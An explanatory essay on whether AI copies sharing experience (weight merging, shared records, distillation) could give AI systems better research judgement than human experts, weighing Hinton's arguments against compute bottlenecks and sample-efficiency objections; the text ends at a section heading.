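# Pooling experience across copies of AI systems and the growth of research judgement

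## What research judgement is, and how copies of an AI system can share experience

Research judgement, which many researchers call "research taste", is the learned ability to tell which questions, experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. A researcher might have a list of twenty possible experiments and the means to run only two. If three of the twenty would teach her something important, two chosen at random will include at least one of those three about 28% of the time. Research judgement is what usually lets an experienced colleague do better than chance with the same list, often without being able to say quite how.

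People acquire research judgement slowly. A researcher may find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months or years to learn whether a whole project was worth starting, so one career provides few lessons of that kind. A company can run many copies of the same AI model at once, and in principle whatever one copy learns could reach all the others. Researchers disagree about whether this pooling would give AI systems better judgement than any human has, and about how much more research would result.

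### Proposing and recognising

Writing a good list of twenty takes a different ability from choosing well among its entries. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its definition and measures each ability separately. Both measures use a paper's expected impact, I(p), which is the sum of its expected citations in each year after publication. The ability to recognise good ideas is the probability that a model, shown two papers from the same field and period, picks the one with the larger I(p). The ability to propose them is the average I(p) of the follow-up ideas a model produces when it starts from published papers.

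A researcher can be good at recognising promising experiments but bad at proposing them, or the reverse. The first kind of researcher will pick the best two of twenty poor experiments, while the second will write an excellent list and choose from it at random. For AI systems the imbalance could become severe, because a thousand copies can write a thousand lists overnight while the budget still pays for only two experiments.

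Citations measure worth only roughly, because they also reflect popularity. They reveal little about the smaller decisions inside a project, such as which odd result to chase and when to give up. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a somewhat wider notion of research judgement that includes choosing what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. They gave agents built on six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals from it. They then compared the proposals with the papers human researchers published in those areas in 2026, using how closely those papers matched one another as the human level. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The agents often chose the same problems as the human researchers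 but seldom the same concrete approaches.

To check whether the best ideas might be ones that nobody else had, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals without knowing where they came from. The proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so agreement with the crowd probably does reflect judgement to some extent. However, the six models include light ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the figures may understate what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do.

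### Where judgement enters research

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut divides the production of research into three factors. The first is throughput, which is the number of experiments that get done and the speed at which data come in. With the list of twenty, a budget for four experiments instead of two would raise throughput. The second is how much general insight a researcher draws from each observation. For example, a researcher might learn something from one failed run that holds for the next ten. The third is the quality of the experiments chosen, which here means picking the right two from the list.

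Choosing experiments takes judgement as well as deliberate planning. A researcher can reason at length about which experiment would best distinguish between two hypotheses, but that reasoning has to start from some sense of what a good experiment looks like. Sourbut argues that even the best reasoner in the world would still have to run experiments.

Machine-learning researchers use the term sample efficiency for how much a learner gains from each observation. It matters twice over here, because judgement is itself something that people learn by watching experiments succeed and fail. (Sourbut treats it as a stock that grows with such observations and decays as the field moves on.)

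More copies do not raise all three factors equally. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each employee, giving 900 times the cognitive labour. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably still hold progress back, though the extra labour could extract significantly more insight from the same computing power, in part through better experiments. In Sourbut's terms, the copies add little throughput by themselves, so most of their contribution has to come through the other two factors. Five interviews from early 2025 are weak evidence, but the reasoning does not depend much on who gave it.

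Sourbut also holds that judgement is mostly specific to a field. He argues that natural selection gave children and young animals an instinct for play and novelty, which helps them learn to control their bodies and get along with others. That instinct doesn't help people tell which experiment will reveal most about a new material or an unfamiliar mathematical object, so they have to learn this from experience in the field. He observes that experts who move to another area almost always contribute only after they have come to know it in some depth. Some general habits do carry over, such as playfulness, open-mindedness and planning with novelty in mind. People also differ in how keen they are to explore and how well they learn from experience. He thinks these differences can be mistaken for differences in general judgement, when they are differences in the ability to acquire field-specific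 judgement.

The judgement that Tong and colleagues' model learned from citations carried over to fields outside its training, which seems to conflict with this view. But it may be a different kind of judgement, because guessing citations from a title and an abstract depends more on a feel for broad topics, which fields plausibly share, than on a feel for which of two experiments will work. If Sourbut is right, pooling helps less than the number of copies suggests. A thousand copies spread over a thousand fields give each field one copy's worth of experience, and the advantage over a human career appears only where many copies work on the same sort of problem.

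### Copies, weights and context

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Together, the weights store what the network learned in training. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples of weights, and says that even a specialist would struggle to tell from such numbers what a model was for.

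Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. Training is slow if the rate is too small, but if it is too large, the weights overshoot and the errors grow.

A copy is one running instance of a model, and all copies of a model start from identical weights. Developers normally freeze those weights before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a user who praises a model during a chat does not change its weights. Copies differ in their context, which is the text available to a copy while it works, such as instructions, files and the results of its own commands. Several companies now offer contexts of one to two million tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text), and a copy can learn a good deal from its context. The context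 is lost when the session ends unless something saves it.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience a system gains while in use, after training. Developers could keep adjusting the system's weights, but new training tends to overwrite what the weights already store. This loss is sometimes abrupt, and researchers then call it catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old training material with the new is one way to partly prevent it. Even so, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

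Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher can be the same model with helpful text in its context, and the student then learns to behave as if it had read that text.

### Three channels for a lesson

Suppose a copy of an AI system is training a small language model and the run fails. The error falls for two thousand steps and then rises steeply. The copy suspects corrupt data, spends an hour checking and finds nothing wrong. It then cuts the learning rate to a tenth, and the rerun succeeds. The copy can easily state that the original learning rate was too high for that model. It is harder to describe how the error curve looked just before it turned, or why the data were the wrong place to start. This harder part is closer to judgement, and at the moment it exists only in that copy's context.

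The developer could move the lesson into the weights. The copy trains briefly on its own session, its weights shift a little, and the developer merges that shift with the shifts from other copies and hands the result to all of them. If θ₀ stands for the weights that every copy started from and θᵢ for the weights of copy i after it has learned, the simplest merged model of N copies is

θ₀ + (1/N) Σ (θᵢ − θ₀),

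the starting weights plus the average change. What passes on is a change in behaviour that nobody has to put into words, so in principle it can include the feel for the curve. It arrives as soon as the training and merging are done.

The formula also shows how merging can lose the lesson. If one copy in a thousand met the bad learning rate, averaging keeps a thousandth of its change. Larger multipliers keep more of it, but they also enlarge every other copy's change, and the changes may conflict. The copy may also fail to learn the lesson before any merging. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that when someone tries to update weights at runtime, usually either the model forgets or the day's work yields so little useful data that only a very small update is possible, and one failed run provides very little data. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) adds that knowledge stored in one model's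 parameters is difficult to transfer to other agents. Copies with common starting weights mostly avoid this problem, but the company will face it when it replaces the model with one of a different design.

A shared record is much quicker. The copy writes a note in a file that every copy can read, recording that the run diverged at this learning rate, that a tenth of it worked, and that the data were fine. Another copy can use the note on its next task without any training. People can inspect and correct the note, and it remains available after the model that wrote it is replaced. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights kept an external store of verdicts and corrections from its past work. With the model Mistral Large, its single-try success rate was 2.6 times that of a baseline that could only search a fixed collection of documents. The stores remained useful when other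 models used them.

The record holds only what somebody put in it, so it probably won't include what the curve looked like unless the copy also saves the raw log. The reader's context also has limited room, and with thousands of copies writing, the note about the learning rate is one of thousands that could go in it.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler loss. In its experiment, agents that had past attempts to read often skipped inspecting and verifying the task at hand. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) attempted 109 tasks, which included repairing code, fixing database queries and taking measurements in a simulated laboratory. Sixteen attempts at each task ran in parallel from the same weights and context, and selected attempts stayed in the context for later tasks, so the setup was a small pool of copies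 with a shared record. The best way of keeping that record raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and also training the weights on the attempts raised it to 51.6%. The added training partly corrected the agents' habit of skipping checks.

The same could easily happen with the learning-rate note, since a copy whose run really did fail because of corrupt data could read the note, lower the rate and look no further. Mirtaheri and colleagues also used tasks that a program can grade within minutes. Their result is good evidence that copies can share knowledge of a working environment, but much weaker evidence about choosing between research projects, where no such grader exists.

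Finally, the developer can train the next model on the logs of the present one. A log keeps the whole session, including the error curve and the wasted hour. From thousands of logged runs, a new model might learn which curves come before a failure, even though no copy wrote that down. The wait for a new model is usually long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the ordinary cycle with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developer trains, freezes, evaluates and releases it, and users then work with the frozen version for months. But Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on real use and produces a new version of the weights every five hours.

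That kind of speed depends on quick feedback. Programmers react to a piece of code almost at once, but judging whether a line of research was worthwhile takes much longer. Logs also preserve bad habits. If most copies waste an hour checking the data first, a model that learns to imitate them will do the same, unless the training somehow marks that hour as a mistake. And a rare lesson can get lost among millions of routine sessions.

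Google researchers Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models lack a way to move what they learn in context into their long-term parameters, and propose an offline "sleep" phase to do it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method distils recent material into new parameters, to avoid overwriting older knowledge, and then has the model practise on examples it generates itself. When the researchers taught a model to translate into a series of new languages, it retained almost all of what it had learned of the earlier ones. The article, from November 2026, still treats the method's use in Google's products as hypothetical. The method also covers only what a single model has seen, so copies would still need some way to share what each one learns.

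### Three positions

Some people think pooled experience will give AI systems better research judgement than any human expert, because many copies together can observe far more research than one person can in a career. Others think judgement improves only as fast as experiments produce results, and that extra copies do not add the computing power those experiments need. Still others think research judgement is largely tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words, and that it passes only between those who practise research together.

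## The case that pooled experience will surpass any human expert's

The best-known argument for this position comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He made it in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a public lecture in Cambridge in May 2023, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). His argument is about learning in general, and most of the further steps needed to apply it to research judgement come from other people.

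### Why copies can share and brains cannot

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton starts from the fact that digital hardware is made so precisely that any two machines run the same program in exactly the same way. A network's weights can therefore move from one machine to another and still work. As long as somebody keeps a file of the weights, the network can be run again even after every machine it ran on is gone, and Hinton calls such a network immortal. The drawbacks of this approach are high energy use and the need for precise manufacture.

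Hinton then considers analog hardware that works more like a brain. It would use very little power and learn by exploiting the quirks of its own components. Its weights would be useless in any other device, because no other device would have the same quirks, so what it had learned would be lost when it stopped working. Similarly, the strength of a connection in a teacher's brain is useless to her pupil, whose brain has no matching connection. She can only speak and demonstrate while he adjusts his own brain until he produces something similar. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". It is a form of distillation in which the pupil learns only from the teacher's behaviour.

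Digital copies of a model can share what they learn faster than people can. A thousand copies can each study a different set of data and work out how their weights should change, and then all adopt the average of those changes. This is possible because the copies start out identical, so the ten-thousandth weight does the same job in every copy. In Hinton's illustration, as reported in an unofficial lecture summary by Stellar Moments, a thousand students at a university each take a different course. If they could share weights, every student would know the content of all thousand courses after a few years.

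Hinton adds that digital networks can learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, for all the weights at once. He says it scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and cites as evidence chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which he says can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In another lecture that Stellar Moments summarises, he says that GPT-5 does this with about 1% as many connections as a human brain.

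This is good evidence that pooling works for knowledge. Developers train large models in roughly the way Hinton describes, with many copies each processing a slice of the data and averaging after every small step so that they never diverge. But the copies mostly pooled what they learned from text that people had written, and learning from text evidently gives a great deal of knowledge without as much judgement. The models in Zhong and colleagues' comparison had been trained on far more text than any researcher has read, yet the ideas in their proposals still fell far short of the human level.

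For pooling to produce better judgement than any expert's, copies would probably have to learn from research they do themselves. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports that Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, made a similar point about AI generally at a conference in Shanghai. He said that AI was gradually reaching the limits of human data and that training on such data could not generate new knowledge. He expects an "era of experience" to follow, with continual learning at its core. Hinton's argument would then apply to data from the copies' own research. Pooling's success with human data is encouraging, but the copies would now be apart for days or weeks between exchanges, and it is much less certain that their weights could still be combined after that.

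### A hundred bits and a trillion bits

Hinton estimates that a sentence holds about 100 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For copies with a trillion connections, he says in a podcast excerpt on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, each exchange involves "of the order of a trillion bits", which is ten billion times as many. He has also given other figures. One of the lecture summaries compares 100 bits with a billion, a ratio of ten million, and the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, from June 2025, describes copies as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". These differences hardly affect the argument, because all of the ratios are enormous.

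Someone who works forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years has a career of 80,000 hours. If she spent all of it listening to one sentence every five seconds, she would hear about 58 million sentences, or 5.8 billion bits. That is about 0.6% of what the copies exchange in a single round.

However, the two figures measure different things. Written English carries roughly one bit per letter once its predictability is taken into account, so 100 bits is a fair estimate of how much a sentence tells someone who couldn't have guessed it. The trillion bits is the size of the message, at about one bit per connection, regardless of how much of it is new. Suppose that since the last exchange, a copy has learned only that one learning rate was too high for one model. It still sends a change for each of its trillion connections, even though a sentence could have conveyed the lesson.

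A short sentence can also be very useful to a listener who already knows a lot. "Check the learning rate before you check the data" is well under 100 letters, and it could save an experienced colleague an hour a week for years, because she can work out for herself when the advice applies.

Hinton's ratio is therefore an upper limit on how much could pass between copies, and does not measure how much they have learned that is worth passing on. For research judgement, the ratio matters mostly because of tacit knowledge. If a feel for error curves consists of thousands of slight changes in what a researcher notices, it cannot be put into words, but a change in weights might convey it. That is probably the best reason to take his figure seriously, though sharing weight changes helps only once some copy has acquired the feel.

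### What one career allows

The other half of the case concerns the limits on people. Each generation of researchers has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and the amount to learn keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he looked for signs of it among inventors with US patents. Their age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, they were becoming less likely to switch fields, and their average team size was growing by about 17% per decade.

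*Age and Great Invention* (2010) studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which they did the work that made them famous rose by about six years, and the age at which they began producing major ideas rose by about eight. They did not make up for the later start by being more productive later in life, so the most creative part of their careers became shorter.

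A developer, by contrast, pays for a model's training once, and every copy starts with the full benefit of that training and never retires. Research judgement also goes out of date as a field moves on, which may favour pooling even more than the limited length of human careers does. When a field moves fast, a researcher who gains one year of experience per year may only just keep up, while a large pool could in principle renew its experience much faster.

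A researcher also gets few lessons in a career. If she works on one project at a time and each takes two years, in forty years she will learn how twenty projects turned out. Someone who learned to forecast the weather from only twenty days of it would do badly. Researchers do better than this suggests because they also watch their colleagues' projects and read about others, but published papers seldom describe failures.

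Jones and Bruce Weinberg later reported, however, in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011) that physicists did their prize-winning work unusually young in the 1920s and 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new. Long experience of the older physics was apparently less useful then, and might even have been a handicap. A pool with a thousand careers' worth of experience in a field could have the same trouble when the field's foundations change.

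### Agents that report back

Oliver Sourbut applies this kind of reasoning to research judgement. He says that, in principle, copies of an AI system could share their observations and experiences directly, that there could be far more copies than there are researchers, and that together they could observe far more than the longest-lived human expert. They could also spend much longer thinking about what each experiment implied and how to design the next.

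Sourbut, however, thinks it is unclear how high the ceiling is. AI systems start with some judgement picked up from hints in their training data, but the judgement that matters at the frontier of a field is often unwritten, and companies keep some of it secret. He sees two ways for the systems to get it. Developers could draw it from existing experts, perhaps by training on lab notes or interviews, though he points out that people usually learn more by trying research than by reading or talking about it. The systems could also learn by doing research themselves, perhaps under expert supervisors, with sensors and instruments that let them observe and handle the work. He compares the upfront cost to that of hiring junior researchers.

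In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes how such learning might be organised, an idea he credits to a conversation with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs, learn from them, and bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind model", which would distil the lessons of all the agents in batches. The agents could be quite specialised, each with a common core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge its job required.

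Millidge's picture differs from Hinton's scheme in a way that could matter for research. Hinton's scheme averages weight changes, which requires copies with identical weights. In Millidge's, the central model learns from what the agents do, so an agent that has spent months on protein chemistry can become very different from one that has spent them on compilers. The drawback is that this relies on distillation, which Hinton considers slow between people. It should be faster between models, because a student model can see the probability its teacher gave to every possible next word, while a human pupil hears only the word the teacher chose. It could still miss things that rarely affect what the teacher writes.

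Patel thinks continual learning will be the main source of further improvement once AI systems reach human level, and he expects systems that can "copy and merge all their learnings" within a decade or two. He is much less impressed by present systems. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher told them that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for each small task after that, and that people are valuable because they learn such things as they work. Research judgement consists largely of small local decisions like the biologist's, so an agent that couldn't learn to make them would have little to contribute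 to the central model.

### Nine careers a day

AI copies already run in large numbers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If they ran around the clock, they would work 720,000 hours a day, equal to nine careers of 80,000 hours, and would complete more than a thousand such careers within four months.

But an agent can run for an hour without anyone learning from it. Sutton described most machine learning as a way of moving human knowledge into "static, non-learning AI", which fits an agent with frozen weights whose context and logs nobody keeps. Agents would spend many of the remaining hours on routine programming, which teaches little about which research is worth doing. Some agents would also repeat one another's experience, and Patel expects each additional batch of agents to learn less that is new.

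A career also has an order that a day of parallel work lacks. What a researcher learns in her third year changes what she tries in her fourth, and by her tenth she is making mistakes she couldn't have made as a student. The 30,000 agents each have one day, and they all start it with the same experience. If they share lessons every night, the pool gets 365 very broad rounds of learning a year. A day of this work isn't equivalent to nine careers, though learning this way might be better or worse than learning over a career.

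Suppose each of the 30,000 agents took on its own two-year project. After the first day, the agents would have worked nine careers' worth of hours between them, but none would know how its project had turned out. After two years, if somebody could pay for all the experiments, they would have the results of 30,000 projects, the same number that 1,500 researchers together get from their own work in a lifetime. So pooling could still give AI systems far more experience of finished projects than any person has, but it would take longer than the number of hours suggests.

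Counting hours may also understate some kinds of AI experience. Patel points out that a human-level AI worker could read a company's entire message history and document store in minutes. People spend much of their careers reading, and an hour of an agent's reading could be worth many hours of a person's.

### How much a copy learns from each experience

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, answered Hinton's lecture a few days later in *Mortal Komputation* (2023), a post on his blog. He objected that Hinton's argument leaves out how much each copy learns. If a copy learns far less than a person does from the same interaction, having many copies may only make up for that shortfall. If each copy learns a fraction r of what a person would, then N copies that share everything perfectly learn as much as r × N people. When r is one thousandth, 10,000 copies learn as much as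 ten people, and a good research group could match them.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on r. If r were one thousandth, Anthropic's nine careers a day would shrink to one career every 111 days, even if every hour counted. The pooled experience would still overtake any human expert's within a year. If r were one hundred-thousandth, a single career would take about 30 years, leaving almost no advantage over a person. Huszár's objection is therefore serious, but whether it defeats the argument depends on the value of r for research judgement, which nobody knows.

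Progress since 2023 has weakened the objection for some kinds of learning. When Huszár wrote, it was natural to think of a network as learning by small adjustments to its weights, which usually takes many examples. An agent can now read the log of one failed run and avoid the same mistake on the next attempt. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, keeping selected past attempts in context was enough to raise the success rate substantially. For such lessons, r is surely much higher than one thousandth.

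But that learning lasts only as long as the context or the record does. The developer has to train the model to put it into the weights, and Huszár's point still applies to that training. Sourbut agrees that this basic training seems to need far more examples than people do. He speculates that learning from context, light retraining and distillation could together make AI systems at least as sample-efficient as humans. In particular, a copy might learn something quickly from its context, and the developer could then distil that into the weights. But he also wrote in 2025 that the agents he had used were only a little better at trying things out and testing them than those of the previous two years. Patel thought in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

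Hinton has a different reply. He argues that a model can improve without new observations. Fortune (2026) reports that he imagines a model reasoning from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs. At least one of the beliefs must be wrong, so the model has found something to correct. He thinks language models could get "hugely smarter without a lot more data" this way, and predicts that AI will surpass the best mathematicians within a decade.

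The reply is most convincing for mathematics, where more reasoning can often show which belief to give up. In other fields, a contradiction may only show what to investigate. A model might believe that a drug works by lowering blood pressure, and also that it helps patients whose blood pressure stayed the same. If the model can't work out from existing data which belief is false, somebody will have to run a trial. The contradiction does help with choosing the trial, so Hinton's mechanism could improve judgement a little even in these fields.

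### Experts and organisations

Sourbut suggests that the fairer comparison may be between AI systems and whole research organisations, which already outlive their members and pool what they know. Organisations are much harder to surpass than individual experts. Anthropic's 30,000 agents work 720,000 hours a day, so they would take less than three days to match the two million hours that a laboratory of 1,000 researchers works in a year. But a field of 100,000 researchers averages about 550,000 hours a day over the year, and the agents work only about 1.3 times as many. If the agents also learned less from each hour than people do, the field would be well ahead.

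Organisations pool experience badly. Sourbut notes that people can communicate only part of their research experience, and that committees sometimes outperform individuals but are slow. When a senior researcher leaves, the organisation loses much of her judgement. The growth in team size that Jones describes is partly a response to the same difficulty, since a problem that needs five specialities now usually needs five people, each of whom has to trust the others on matters they can't judge themselves. A model that had learned from work in all five could weigh them against each other itself.

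Copying would also spread the best judgement more widely than any organisation can. An organisation's best judge of experiments can attend only so many meetings, so most of its projects go ahead without her. Patel observes that people differ enormously in how much they contribute to intellectual work, while copies of a model are about equally capable. He thinks this currently counts against AI systems, because so much of the value comes from the very best people and the models don't match them. If a model ever matched them, every copy would have that ability.

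Even so, surpassing every human expert wouldn't by itself show that AI systems had better judgement than the institutions those experts work in. An expert's decisions already draw on colleagues who warn her off bad ideas and students who try ideas she doubts. At least at first, copies that learn by doing research would depend on much the same people.

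## The case that experiments, not copies, limit how fast judgement grows

Copies can pool only what at least one of them has observed. In machine learning, the most instructive observations come from experiments, and each experiment needs computing power, which copying a model does not add. If a company has enough computing power for ten experiments a day, its copies see ten results a day in total, whether there are a hundred copies or a million.

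### Judgement as a stock

Sourbut compares research judgement to capital, such as a factory's machinery, which a firm builds up by investing and loses through wear. A researcher builds judgement by observing experiments, directly or through colleagues and textbooks, and loses some of it as she forgets and as the field moves on. Each experiment therefore gives her a result and makes her slightly better at choosing the next one.

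Sourbut sets this out in words. The following formula is only an illustration of his verbal model:

dK/dt = sV − δK

K is the judgement of one copy (or one researcher), V is the number of experiments it observes per month, s is its sample efficiency, and δ is the rate at which its judgement decays. The losses grow along with K, until they cancel the gains and judgement settles at

K = sV/δ.

Suppose 100 researchers in a laboratory each run ten experiments a month, 1,000 in total. If they share nothing, each learns from 10. If a tenth of the others' experience reaches each researcher, she learns from her own 10 and a tenth of the other 990, the equivalent of 109 experiments. If half reaches her, the total is 505, and if all of it does, 1,000. Perfect pooling would therefore give about nine times as much judgement as sharing a tenth, but only about twice as much as sharing half.

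So the gain from pooling depends on how well people already share. In a large group it is roughly 1/f, where f is the fraction of other people's experience that reaches each person. Sourbut thinks this fraction is probably quite high within a single company or research community. If he is right, the fair comparison for a pool of copies is closer to the laboratory whose members share half their experience than to a hundred researchers working alone.

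Adding copies without adding experiments therefore leaves K unchanged. If 10,000 copies replace the 100 researchers and the laboratory still runs 1,000 experiments a month, each copy can learn from at most 1,000 experiments a month. The extra copies might study each result more closely, but that helps only if it raises s.

Career length matters less in this model than it seemed to in the comparison of working hours. If judgement decays at 2% a month, a researcher has after ten years about 91% of the judgement she would have if she worked for ever, so a copy gains little just from never retiring. A pool can gain from running more experiments per month. If it started with no judgement but learned as much from each experiment as people do, it would overtake the laboratory that shares a tenth in about six months, and the one that shares half in about three years. If it learned only a tenth as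 much from each experiment, it would level off just below the laboratory that shares a tenth, as Huszár's objection suggests.

The formula leaves out two opposing effects. More experiments may move the frontier faster, which makes old judgement decay sooner. If V and δ both double, research goes twice as fast but judgement stays at the same level. Better judgement also leads to more informative experiments. The formula treats all experiments as equally informative, so it probably understates what a pool with good judgement could learn from a fixed budget.

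### What researchers at AI companies expect

In March 2024, Forethought held its five interviews about a scenario in which 30 fast copies replace each employee. It published them in March 2025. In the scenario, the copies had the same skills as the people they replaced and ran on their own machines. The computing power for experiments and training kept growing only at its recent rate.

Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, so more labour would not speed things up enormously. Another could list many promising changes, for example to a network's structure or its training data, but said each would still need computing power to test.

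They disagreed about how much better the copies could choose experiments. One thought that many people already choose well, that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get, and that past experiments offer little guidance for future ones. If that is right, pooling more past experiments would soon stop helping. Another pointed out that the copies could read the entire research literature, which no person can do, and pass ideas quickly across the research community. A third suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies might pick more of those few.

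| Researcher | Progress with the copies | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 10 in 4–5 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | less than from removing all bugs (1.5–2×) | more than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in about 4 months; 10 in 3–4 years | 2–5× | very large |
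| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1–2 | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The last two columns show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go. Forethought summarises the overall estimates as a 2- to 20-fold increase in the speed of progress. That is a large change, but the scenario multiplies labour by 900, which is nearly ten doublings. Each doubling of labour speeds up progress by about 36% on the highest estimate and about 7% on the lowest.

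Two of the researchers expected little from better experimental design, while two others expected it to make the experimental work several times faster. This disagreement matters most for research judgement, and five people are too few to settle it. Their answers also concern copies no more skilled than today's staff, so they are better evidence about the value of extra thought than about the value of better judgement. Forethought found all five through its professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress over the next decade. Such researchers might be expected to play down the limit, yet most of the five named it first.

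A larger set of interviews gave similar results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers saw computing power as an engineering problem that further scaling would ease. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of both. The interviews also covered risks and regulation, so the 14 researchers who did not mention computing power may not have disagreed with those who did.

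### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists have a standard way to describe how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research. His subject is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and so become better at improving it, without any new hardware. With equal weight on both inputs, the formula is

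Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of progress, C is computing power and L is labour, all equal to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) while computing power stays fixed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, had pointed to an estimate of −0.4 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With that value, unlimited labour of unlimited intelligence would make AI progress only about six times as fast. With −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times as fast. Davidson had heard that economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times as fast.

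The interviews do little to narrow this range. With 900 times the labour and the same computing power, the formula gives a speed-up of about 5 if ρ is −0.4, 10 if it is −0.2, and 30 if it is zero. Interviewees estimated speed-ups of 2 to 20, which correspond to values of ρ from about −1 to −0.07.

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many factors of ten. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI systems would become smarter and faster as well. A washing-machine factory that is short of capital has no equivalent of the small-scale experiments that researchers can run. Finally, research depends on experiments rather than on hardware itself. Experiments take less compute as software improves, so their number could grow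 even with fixed hardware.

A sceptic can reply that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, not on small ones. Davidson answers that the number of these large experiments has fallen over the past decade, because companies have expanded their largest runs faster than the world's computing power has grown. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not.

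In the discussion under the paper, a critic objected to the formula on the grounds that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, labour would now be so scarce that extra computing power was almost worthless, yet companies keep buying more of it. Davidson found this convincing and concluded that ρ for total computing power should be above −0.2. But he thought the objection was much weaker against a version of the formula that counts only experiments near the size of the largest runs, because their number hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude and so hasn't grown much faster than labour.

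Most of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, which also determines what V means in the stock model. If copies can learn from small experiments what works at full size, V can grow a great deal without new hardware. Otherwise, V is close to fixed, and adding copies does little for judgement.

The evidence from AI companies is thin. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, uses data to study the same question. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite its conclusion that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. They add that nobody yet knows whether experiments do need this. Hinton and Davidson are among the 22 authors, so even people who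 expect a great deal from AI research accept that the limit might hold.

Chan and colleagues also estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, if they cost about as much to run as today's, a leading company's computing power could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Labour could therefore grow a thousandfold without any new data centres, and ρ matters most in that situation.

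People who agree that computing power for experiments will be a bottleneck can still expect very different outcomes, because they may disagree about how much difference it will make, as a comment on Epoch AI's newsletter points out. Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better software) in under a year without new hardware. He thought the constraint would probably have little effect at first but might limit progress later. Pooling could therefore improve judgement considerably early on, even if experiments eventually limit its growth, as sceptics expect.

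### Learning more from each experiment

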